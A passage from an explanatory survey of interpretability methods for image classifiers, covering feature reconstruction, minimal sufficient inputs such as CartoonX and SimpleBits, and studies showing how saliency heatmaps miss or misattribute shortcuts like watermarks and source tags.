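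Their decoder's pixel error on HOG features was 0.24, against 0.61 for the paired dictionaries and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The search matched the HOG features much better than the paired dictionaries did but came no closer to the original photograph. The decoder did better partly because it was trained to reduce this error and partly because of the prior it learned from photographs.

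The two methods can give different impressions of the same network. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers of AlexNet, which were found by search, the colours and positions of objects are wrong. The trained decoder's pictures from those layers are blurry, but the colours and rough positions are right. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this with a photograph of a red apple and copies tinted green and blue. They could recover the colour from the network's final scores for its thousand labels. Most of the information was in the tiny scores for labels the network scored as unlikely, and removing the five largest scores made little difference to the picture. A search that only has to match the scores approximately can probably succeed without matching such small values.

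The search returns another image that the model would treat in nearly the same way, while the trained decoder returns a best guess at what the original looked like. The search's image suits the argument about the sea and the car, which needs an image that the model could hardly distinguish from the one it got wrong. The decoder's guess is more useful for finding out what information survives in the representation. Anyone who shows a reconstruction should therefore say how they made it.

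Dosovitskiy and Brox also investigated why information was lost. They retrained AlexNet together with the decoder, solely to preserve the image, and could then reconstruct the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. The layer was therefore large enough to hold nearly everything in the picture, and the ordinary AlexNet had lost detail there because it was trained to classify.

### Encoders in current use

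HOG detectors and AlexNet are now mainly of historical interest. Many current systems use an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per small patch, for other software to use. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction to compare two closely related encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and produce consistent features for different views of an image.

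Researchers trained separate decoders for two image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, on 115,000 photographs and then reconstructed photographs that the decoders hadn't seen. They scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original through a third network and measuring how similar the resulting vectors were. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes tested, and the differences were statistically significant. The result held whether the third network was CLIP or a larger version of SigLIP2. The CLIP result matters because scores from a SigLIP2 network might be biased towards SigLIP2's reconstructions. The researchers attribute the difference to the encoders' training goals. The encoders have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned from English text only and SigLIP2 from many languages, so the training data could also have contributed.

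Allakhverdov and colleagues also used the decoder to test edits to the representation. They took 1,024 photographs, made copies with red and blue swapped, and looked for a single rotation or reflection that would turn each original patch vector into the swapped one. They then applied it to the features of new photographs and decoded the result. The decoded pictures looked almost identical to reconstructions of photographs whose red and blue channels had been swapped. A similar linear operation made the features of grey photographs decode in colour, and it worked best for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky.

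The decoder had never been trained on these edits, so they are a better test than a single attractive reconstruction. They show that the encoder stores colour in an orderly way that is much the same across photographs, but not whether colour affects the output of a system that uses the encoder.

Newer encoders retain far more detail than many researchers expected. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, describe a common belief that encoders trained to capture meaning must preserve detail poorly. They trained decoders for three such encoders without changing the encoders, and compared the reconstructions with those of SD-VAE, a network built to compress and restore images for image generators. SD-VAE scored 0.62, SigLIP2 0.53, DINOv2 0.49 and MAE 0.16, where lower is better. The measure compares the overall statistics of two large sets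 of images, so it wouldn't reveal a few wrong digits on a number plate. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) got better reconstructions by combining the last several layers of an encoder, which suggests that earlier layers still hold detail that is hard to recover from the final one.

This limits how far the argument about the sea and the car applies to current models. If a reconstruction looks just like the photograph, the error probably arose in a stage after the encoder. That is useful to know, but the reconstruction then shows a reader little that the photograph doesn't.

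The choice of layer also makes a big difference. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) decode classifier features into images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They present the results as showing how the classifier perceives an image. They first decoded the last grid of features from a classifier called SwinV2, which still records where things are. The reconstructions look very like the originals, even in colour and fine detail, and 81% kept the same top label. When they averaged the features over all positions before decoding, only 23% did.

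But SwinV2 itself averages the grid before choosing a label, so the averaged features contain everything needed to determine that label. A decoder that used them fully would always produce a picture with that label. Lost information alone therefore can't explain the 23%, and the decoder must be failing to use some of what it receives. The sharp pictures have the opposite problem, since they show positions that the classifier is about to average away.

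### Showing what, as well as where

A reconstruction of the whole representation only partly answers the complaint that heatmaps show where but not what, because it shows everything the decoder can recover without indicating what mattered. One attempt to combine the two kinds of information, Perception Visualization, pairs a reconstruction with a saliency map.

Neukirch and colleagues change one part of a classifier's representation and see how the reconstructed image changes. They split the classifier's features into a few "concepts", each a direction or group of directions in the representation, and reduce one concept to a quarter of its strength. They decode the original and altered features from the same random starting point, so that any difference between the images should come from the change, and repeat this with several starting points. For photographs of the indigo bunting, one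 concept affected the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches and leaves. However, the altered features may not match any real photograph, and Neukirch and colleagues say the method needs a way to detect this.

In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu uses the original input to guide the inversion, instead of relying on a prior to choose among matching images. The method takes part of the representation, such as a single channel, and works backwards through the network. At each stage, it uses the network's gradients at the original input to estimate the earlier activations that went with that part. Ordinary gradients measure sensitivity, not activations, so the method corrects them with formulas fitted in advance to other images.

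In Shu's checks, selecting nothing produced an empty picture, different channels produced different structures, and substituting the gradients from another photograph changed the result. The last check shows that the picture depends on the original input as well as on the selected features. The method is therefore better suited to showing what one channel responded to in a particular photograph than what the representation has lost. It also works on GPT-2 small, an early language model, where it returns a vector for each token instead of readable text.

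### When the loss comes after the encoder

Models that answer questions about images often have a further stage where detail can be lost, a *connector* that converts the encoder's patch vectors into vectors the language model can process. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the connectors of three such models by training networks to recover the encoder's vectors from each connector's output. They made these networks larger than the connectors so that, if a network failed to recover something, its size was less likely to be the reason.

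One method measures how badly each image patch was recovered and marks the worst patches on the original photograph, without turning the vectors back into pictures. The result looks like a saliency map, but it shows where the model may have lost information instead of which parts mattered to its answer. In one example, the model LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" and wrongly answered "18". Several patches containing the correct answer were among the hardest to recover. The mistake seems careless to someone looking only at the photograph, but it is easier to understand if the digits were already degraded when they reached the language model.

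Li and colleagues report that areas of high loss reliably predict where the models perform poorly. But a patch may be hard to recover even if no information was lost. LLaVA's connector turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, so its size doesn't force it to discard detail, and a different decoder might recover more.

They also checked whether each image kept the same nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar vectors, after passing through the connector. In Qwen2.5-VL, almost 90% of the neighbours changed. But when they used the vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species, the proportion of searches with a correct match in the top five rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. The connector had rearranged the information in a way that made it more useful for that task. A badly recovered patch is a good place to start looking for the cause of a wrong answer, but because the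 connector's changes can also help, confirming the cause would take an experiment that changes the patch and checks whether the answer changes too.

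## The case for showing only what the decision needs

The third option is to show a simplified input, from which a program has removed whatever the output doesn't depend on.

If *x* is the original, *x*′ the simplified version and *f* the model, the aim is to

minimise *I*(*x*′) subject to *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *ε*

Here *I* measures how much information is left, *d* measures how far the output has moved, and *ε* is the largest movement allowed. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) takes this idea from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. Ordinary image compression discards whatever least affects how a photograph looks, while a simplified input leaves out whatever least affects the model's output. In practice, most methods minimise *d* + *λI* instead of fixing a tolerance, and a larger *λ* gives a simpler image but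 lets the output move further.

The result depends on what counts as information. In the two-patch example, the patches are 0.8 and 0.4, and the score is their mean, 0.6. If *I* is the number of patches that haven't been blacked out, removing either one changes the score by at least 0.2. The same picture can also be written as an average of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.2, which is added on the left and subtracted on the right. If *I* is the number of these components kept, the deviation can be removed without changing the score, which leaves (0.6, 0.6).

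A reconstruction gave the same result, but only because this model's representation is the same number as its output. In larger models, the reconstruction and the simplified input can differ, because a representation may retain details that don't affect the output. For example, a good reconstruction of Dosovitskiy and Brox's apple from the classifier's final scores is in colour, but if a grey copy gets the same probability for the apple label, the simplified input can be grey.

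### Cutting away regions and pixels

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) measure information by area. They define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was tiny and included part of a face with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident that this region showed a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal think a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region was much larger because it had to include the evidence for every seal.

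They look for a mask *M* that does well on both counts. It gives each pixel a value from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep), and they minimise

*λ*₁TV(*M*) + *λ*₂AV(*M*) − log *f*(kept) + *λ*₃*f*(removed)^*λ*₄

TV penalises abrupt changes in the mask, and AV is the mask's average value, roughly the fraction of the image kept. The last two terms use the probability the classifier assigns to the chosen label, first when it gets only the kept region and then when it gets only the rest.

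Searching for a mask takes more than a hundred steps per image, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce one in a single step. At first, the network masked the main object regardless of the label. They fixed this by giving it a wrong label 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. As this failure shows, a neat outline of a dog may reflect what the masking network has learned about dogs and not what the classifier needed. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may have its own biases.

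In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) search for a separate mask for each image, with three values per pixel, one for each colour channel. They measure information as the sum of all these values. Starting from the complete image, they fade as much of it as possible to grey while keeping the label's score close to the original.

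Masking the colour channels separately can show that colour mattered, which an ordinary heatmap can't. For school buses, the simplified images stayed largely yellow, but for minivans they were mostly edges with little consistent colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of whole photographs. Of the images it had classified correctly before the swap, the classifier still recognised 83.3% of the minivans but only 8.3% of the school buses. The samples were small (21 minivans and 42 buses), but the difference is large.

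### Removing detail with CartoonX

CartoonX, the method Kolek and colleagues propose, masks *wavelet coefficients* instead of pixels, so unlike a pixel mask, it can remove the texture of a dog's fur and leave the dog's outline. Wavelet coefficients are numbers that describe how an image changes at each position, in three directions and at several scales from fine to coarse. A few coarse coefficients can describe a clear sky, while sharp edges and fur need many fine ones. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) argues for wavelets because keeping few pixels gives a rough, jittery picture, while keeping few wavelet coefficients gives something like a cartoon.

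CartoonX starts with a mask value of 1 for every coefficient. At each of 2,000 steps, it replaces part of each coefficient with random noise, using more noise where the mask value is lower. It then rebuilds the image, runs the classifier and measures how much the output has changed, averaged over 64 samples of noise. It adjusts the mask to reduce the sum of this change and *λ* times the total of the mask values. That total is its measure of information. To display the result, it applies the finished mask to a greyscale version of the photograph, without the noise.

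CartoonX produces a simplified image rather than a heatmap, so a bright area isn't necessarily important. Smooth areas need few coefficients and fine detail needs many, so any sharp detail that remains should matter to the output. In a photograph labelled "sports car", CartoonX blurred out some dogs and another vehicle, which shows that the label didn't depend on their details.

Kolek and colleagues find CartoonX most useful for explaining a classifier's mistakes. A classifier had labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", and in the CartoonX version he seems to be holding a baby. In another photograph, a dog sits on a leopard-patterned chair, and the classifier labelled it "Egyptian cat". The simplified picture joins the dog's head to parts of the chair, which look like a cat's body. As with the car that Vondrick and colleagues found in the sea, an absurd error looks reasonable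 once some detail is removed. However, these interpretations are the researchers' own, and they also show simplified pictures that they couldn't interpret. CartoonX is also slow. It takes 45 seconds to explain an image, while a common gradient-based method takes about half a second.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) later criticised CartoonX in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret. Blurry areas take few coefficients to represent, so CartoonX gains little by removing them. Their method, ShearletX, penalises the total brightness left in the picture. It also replaces wavelets with *shearlets*, which describe angled edges with fewer numbers. It displays results in colour and keeps the original colour where the classifier needs it, such as the green of a frog.

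### Counting bits with SimpleBits

In *When less is more*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) measure information in bits, using Glow, a generative model trained on a large collection of small images. Glow gives any image *x* a probability *p*(*x*), and the information in the image is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values that make up the image. Visually simple images tend to get higher probabilities and therefore fewer bits.

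One version of the SimpleBits method is used while training a classifier. A second network rewrites each image before the classifier learns from it. This network is trained to produce images with few bits, but the classifier must also do well on the original images after a training step on the rewritten ones. Without that condition, the network could replace every picture of a frog with the same picture. When each image contained a handwritten digit next to a piece of clothing, and only the digit mattered, SimpleBits removed the clothing almost completely. This version shows what a classifier can learn from, but it doesn't explain an existing classifier.

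For an existing classifier, SimpleBits shrinks all the weights slightly to mimic a partial loss of training. It then searches for a low-bit image that gets nearly the same predictions as the original and would correct the shrunken weights in much the same way. Schirrmeister and colleagues applied this to misclassified photographs and used the simplified images to guess at the causes of the errors. They tested six of these guesses by editing the original photographs, for example removing some black dots, the top of a tree or the colour. In all six cases, the classifier then gave the correct label.

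These edits are good evidence because they test the guess on the real photograph, though six chosen examples don't show how often the guesses are right. Unlike masks, SimpleBits produces synthetic pictures, and what counts as simple in them depends on Glow, so they raise the same question about priors as a decoder's reconstructions.

### Confident decisions from very few pixels

Simplified inputs can be unrecognizable to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied *sufficient input subsets*, the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold. They say a classifier "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

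Carter and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories. To find a subset of pixels, they masked the image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose masking reduced the classifier's confidence least. Once every pixel was masked, they restored pixels in reverse order until the confidence reached 99%, and the restored pixels formed the subset. For three common networks, the subset averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels. A classifier's confidence is often higher than its accuracy justifies, but this explains only part of the result. After they corrected for it, the average subset for the ResNet18 network grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

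They then kept the last 5% of pixels from each image, about 51 pixels, and trained new classifiers on these alone. The results for ResNet18 were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 95.2% |
| Whole images | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Whole images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |
| Selected 5% | Whole images | 20.9% |

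Random guessing would score 10%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over to new photographs, and that networks can use these patterns instead of recognising objects. They attribute the poor score on whole images to how much those images differ from the training images.

Their supplementary results suggest another explanation. A smaller network, ResNet20, scored 92.5% when trained and tested on whole images, but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. Removing 95% of the pixels seems unlikely to make the task easier unless the selection itself reveals the answer. ResNet18 had selected pixels to support its own predictions, in both the training and test images, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels may reveal what it predicted. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show how much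 information about the object the pixels themselves contain.

Random selection can't leak an answer in this way, and it still preserves much of the information needed for classification. On ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand categories, a network called Inception v3 scored 77.2% on whole images, 64.5% when trained and tested on a random 10% of pixels, and 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected 10%.

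Carter and colleagues also asked four people to name the objects in 100 masked CIFAR-10 images. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on whole images. ResNet18's 94.8% is much higher than the scores on masked images, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the pixels had been selected to suit that network. Other networks trained on whole images, including another copy of ResNet18, got only 26% to 29% right on its selected pixels, not much better than the people did.

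Even so, these classifiers were highly confident about images in which people could recognise very little. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense too, and a method designed to produce sensible pictures would mislead people about the model. They mention that Feng and colleagues used a similar technique in 2018 and found related problems in language models, but didn't test whether the patterns came from the data.

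### When several simplified inputs are enough

One objection is that many different simplified inputs can preserve the same output, so the one shown may be arbitrary. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, the pixels selected for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images because the program always broke ties in the same order. When it broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

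The same problem affects one of their main findings about ImageNet. Using a faster search, they found that the sufficient pixels were often near the borders, which they took as a sign that Inception v3 relied on backgrounds. But the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, unlike the original search, so some of the border pattern may come from the search. The individual subsets are still sufficient, including one for "pizza" that consists mainly of the plate's outline and the table.

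Recent methods differ in how they select parts of an image that are enough for the classifier's decision. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many minimal sets of regions as it can find for each image. A set qualifies if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original score when everything else is blurred, and if no smaller part of the set would do the same. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, rank pixels by how much they help preserve the label across many masked versions of the image. They then add pixels in that order until the original label is the classifier's top prediction.

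Showing several sets is better for someone trying to understand a decision, since a single set doesn't show that others exist. Kelly and colleagues' single set is more convenient for comparing models. They compared 15 ImageNet classifiers and found that the average set covered from 5% of the image for one modern network to 25% for an older one. They warn that such small sets may not make good explanations for people.

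These studies also disagree about what it means to preserve the output. Kelly and colleagues object to score thresholds because an image can reach the threshold without the original label being the classifier's first choice. Their own rule keeps the original label as the first choice, but sometimes with very low confidence. Carter and colleagues, who required a fixed confidence, found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in all 15 models. The different rules may be one reason for this conflict, but the studies also used different networks and photographs. Because the results conflict, the size of a subset isn't a dependable sign of an error.

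### When the search invents evidence

A search that tries thousands of masks can find one that triggers the right label by accident. Masking removes parts of an image, but it also adds things, such as a sharp boundary or a patch of colour. Dabkowski and Gal note that filling a gap with green could suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe". Carter and colleagues distinguish their pixel subsets from *adversarial examples*, images altered to fool a classifier, because the remaining pixels are unchanged. But scattered pixels on a plain background can still form a pattern that wasn't in the photograph.

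Wagner and colleagues measured how serious the problem can be by searching for evidence of an unrelated label in each of 1,000 photographs. They started from a blank image and removed the penalty for keeping too much, which made false evidence easier to produce. The search succeeded every time on all four networks. One mask turned a photograph of a lizard into an image that the classifier labelled "limousine" with a probability of 1.

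They then added a rule that the simplified image may activate a neuron only if the original did, and no more strongly. They enforced it by blocking any search step that would break it. With this rule, the search succeeded on 0.2% of the photographs for one network and on none for the other three. The rule works well against this kind of false evidence, but it needs access to the network's internal calculations.

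Other defences limit the mask's side effects. Kolek and colleagues prove that ShearletX, which masks shearlet coefficients, can't create an edge that wasn't in the original. The proof applies to idealised, continuous images and doesn't rule out misleading combinations of real edges. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to fill the gaps with plausible content, which gave more compact maps with less of the highlighted area outside the object.

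Kolek and colleagues describe a drawback of realistic filling in the CartoonX paper. Suppose the generative model always paints a car next to a traffic light. The search could then remove the car from a street scene without changing the output, because the generative model would put it back. The car would seem unimportant even if the classifier depended on it. Kolek and colleagues therefore prefer random noise, although it makes the images less natural.

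### Enough is not the same as used

Even a truly sufficient region may not show everything the model used on the original input. In the earlier example, one model needs a wheel *and* a window, while the other needs a wheel *or* a window. The smallest sufficient region contains both parts for the "and" model but only one for the "or" model, although the "or" model responds to both.

Simplified inputs distinguish the two models better than the heatmaps, which were identical for both, but a full explanation also needs the destroying region. Removing either part changes the "and" model's output, while both must be removed to change the "or" model's. This is a good reason to report the simplified input and the destroying region separately. Dabkowski and Gal's combined mask is easier to read but can hide the distinction. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*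 (2025) also treats sufficiency and necessity as different properties, and adds a completeness requirement that can include matching the original confidence.

A sufficient region can also leave out evidence against a label. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, the networks were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on the whole images. Removing the other pixels raised the score, so those pixels had affected the original output, but nobody could tell this from the simplified image.

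The best reply is to treat a simplified input as a hypothesis and test it on the full image. Wagner and colleagues did this by swapping the colours of the school buses, and Schirrmeister and colleagues did it by editing the misclassified photographs. Both edits left most of the original image in place, so the change in the output is better evidence of what the model used than a few pixels on a grey background.

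## What heatmaps over raw inputs have hidden and revealed

The best-known success of heatmaps also depended on editing the original photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs.

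The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that shares out the output score layer by layer. For some photographs, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition had missed the tags for many years.

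Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

The "Clever Hans" in their title was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues in the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a good reconstruction, like the horse's correct answers, doesn't reveal how the result came about. The objection also applies to the tagged photographs, since a reconstruction might have shown both the horse and the tag without indicating that the classifier depended on the tag.

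The neural network had its own shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers noticed this only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. They had probably missed it at first because a blue border around an aeroplane looks like sky.

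### Shortcuts with a place of their own

Recent audits have found similar shortcuts in medical images. In *Chest Disease Detection In X-Ray Images Using Deep Learning Classification Method* (2025), the classifiers were highly accurate, but Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the lungs in some X-rays, including masks over patients' personal information. Only certain categories of image had these masks, so they helped the classifiers predict the category. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts maps into groups and compares them with an outline of the lungs. The areas that contributed to shortcuts lay outside the lungs, while those that contributed to the diagnosis mostly overlapped them.

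A planted shortcut gives a clearer test, because the right answer is known. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained to tell cars from cats on photographs in which every car image had a white 5×5-pixel marker in the top left corner. The model's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. On marked test images, the brightest point of the gradient map fell inside the marker 96% of the time, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always did. This rarely happened for a model trained without the marker.

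On unmarked images, Grad-CAM's brightest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time. The heatmap may be correct, since the model could treat a missing marker as evidence for a cat. But a person would see an ordinary patch of background highlighted and have no way to tell what the highlight meant.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, questioned whether the horse heatmap was good evidence. They trained three kinds of model on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. For the first kind, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the animal. The third was trained on photographs without watermarks.

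They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random dog above a random cat, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC of the model trained on the uneven split fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that the model had learned the shortcut. The model trained on the even split scored about 89% either way. A map that reflects what a model learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the model that learned the shortcut.

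That didn't happen with any of the five methods they tested, which included LRP with the settings from the horse study. In all three kinds of model, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while the model's training split (uneven or even) explained only 2% to 3%.

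Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the models performed about as well, but two of the methods, including one version of LRP, now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there. These methods depended strongly on which numbers encoded the pixels. Gradient times input has the same weakness, since it cannot highlight a black ball when black is zero.

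There are some reasons for caution. The measure doesn't account for whether a score counts for or against a label, and the study used only one network design. The AUC of the model trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 85% on the uneven split, so watermarks did affect it somewhat, and some of the importance assigned to them may be genuine. A model can also use an uninformative watermark to infer what is beneath it. In the horse study, LRP did distinguish the two classifiers, since the network's map highlighted the horse.

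Still, a highlighted watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence that a model relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the heatmap to decide where to look, but they showed that the watermark mattered by cutting and pasting it.

### Maps that barely depend on the label or the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog, but the flute map shows that the same highlighting can accompany an absurd label. Rudin criticises the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label.

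The example is a single photograph without measurements. Rescaling the maps could also make very weak evidence for a flute look as bright as strong evidence for a husky. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains mathematically why one popular method produces nearly the same map for every label.

*Guided backpropagation* is a modified gradient. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient is calculated backwards from the output and stops at any ReLU whose value was zero. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU. Its maps are much cleaner than ordinary gradient maps and often show fur, eyes and whiskers clearly.

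Nie and colleagues prove that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map *s*ₖ(*x*) for label *k* is approximately the image itself:

*s*ₖ(*x*) ≈ *x*, for every label *k*

Each filter is a small random pattern that responds to an image patch only if the two are positively correlated. Averaging the filters that respond to a patch cancels out their differences and leaves a pattern that resembles the patch. An ordinary gradient multiplies these filters by positive and negative weights, which also cancel out, so only noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the pattern remains. Adding up the results for all the patches rebuilds the picture, and the label makes almost no difference. For colour filters of 3×3 pixels, roughly a thousand are enough to get within an error of 0.1.

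The proof doesn't directly cover trained networks, whose filters aren't random. In VGG-16, a trained classifier, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. On 10,000 other photographs, switching between two random labels changed the guided maps much less than the ordinary ones. Guided backpropagation is therefore closer to a rough reconstruction of the input than to a map of what mattered for the label.

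In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. Ordinary gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps didn't, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both still showed a clear bird when the network could no longer recognise one.

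Other methods gave mixed results, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph before multiplying. With both, people could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the positive and negative signs, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A map that draws the two signs in different colours could therefore show a change that a brightness-only map hides.

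*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the images. In tests where each image contained two objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. This fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network trained to ignore one object may filter it out in its early layers. Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal something about a trained network, but very little about why the network chose one label over another.

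Researchers still use the randomisation check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from a new vision transformer. A method that fails the check on a suitable task has a serious problem, but passing shows only that the map changes with the model's weights, not that the map is accurate.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Someone auditing a real model usually doesn't know where to look, unlike the textbook's author, who knew which corner to check in the planted-marker test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw explanations of dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue, and rated whether they would recommend each classifier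 for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one group that there might be such cues.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

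Without a warning, the heatmaps lowered the median rating of flawed models from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubts, but people still didn't reject the models. The warning didn't change the median for people with heatmaps. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a label depends on a chosen property, clearly rejected the flawed models.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps for hand X-rays containing a planted hospital tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag switched its answer to the associated category in more than 85% of images, and as sound if this happened in fewer than 10%. Gradient maps scored 0.65 for the flawed model and 0.56 for the sound one, both within the moderate range (0.5 to 0.7) on the study's similarity scale. An auditor who saw the sound model's map could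 easily blame a tag that had no effect, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But an explanation also has to make the evidence it contains noticeable. Experts looking for exactly this kind of problem missed the blue padding around the aeroplanes.

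Another planted cue was a blurred background. The researchers had trouble seeing it in the heatmaps even when they knew the model relied on it. Unlike the tag, which is an object in the picture, the blur changes the appearance of things already there.

### Properties that share a location

Heatmaps work best when a model's shortcut occupies its own part of the image. If the highlighted area contains a copyright tag and nothing else of interest, the location almost reveals the cause. But colour, texture and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map can highlight the right pixels and still leave the viewer to guess which property mattered. The patch of sea that a detector mistook for a car is an extreme example.

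In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave bird photographs random labels and then altered part of every photograph labelled positive, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Only the alteration could predict the label, so any highly accurate model had to be using it. Of 100 models, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and a correct heatmap for these should have placed nearly all its importance inside the altered area.

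None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP, which estimates the average effect of adding each part of the image to different combinations of the others, did best. On average, it placed 69% of the importance inside an altered area that covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have placed 40% there. Its results varied greatly with the type of alteration. For watermarks, SHAP's percentage rose steadily as the model became more accurate during training, but for most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or erratic.

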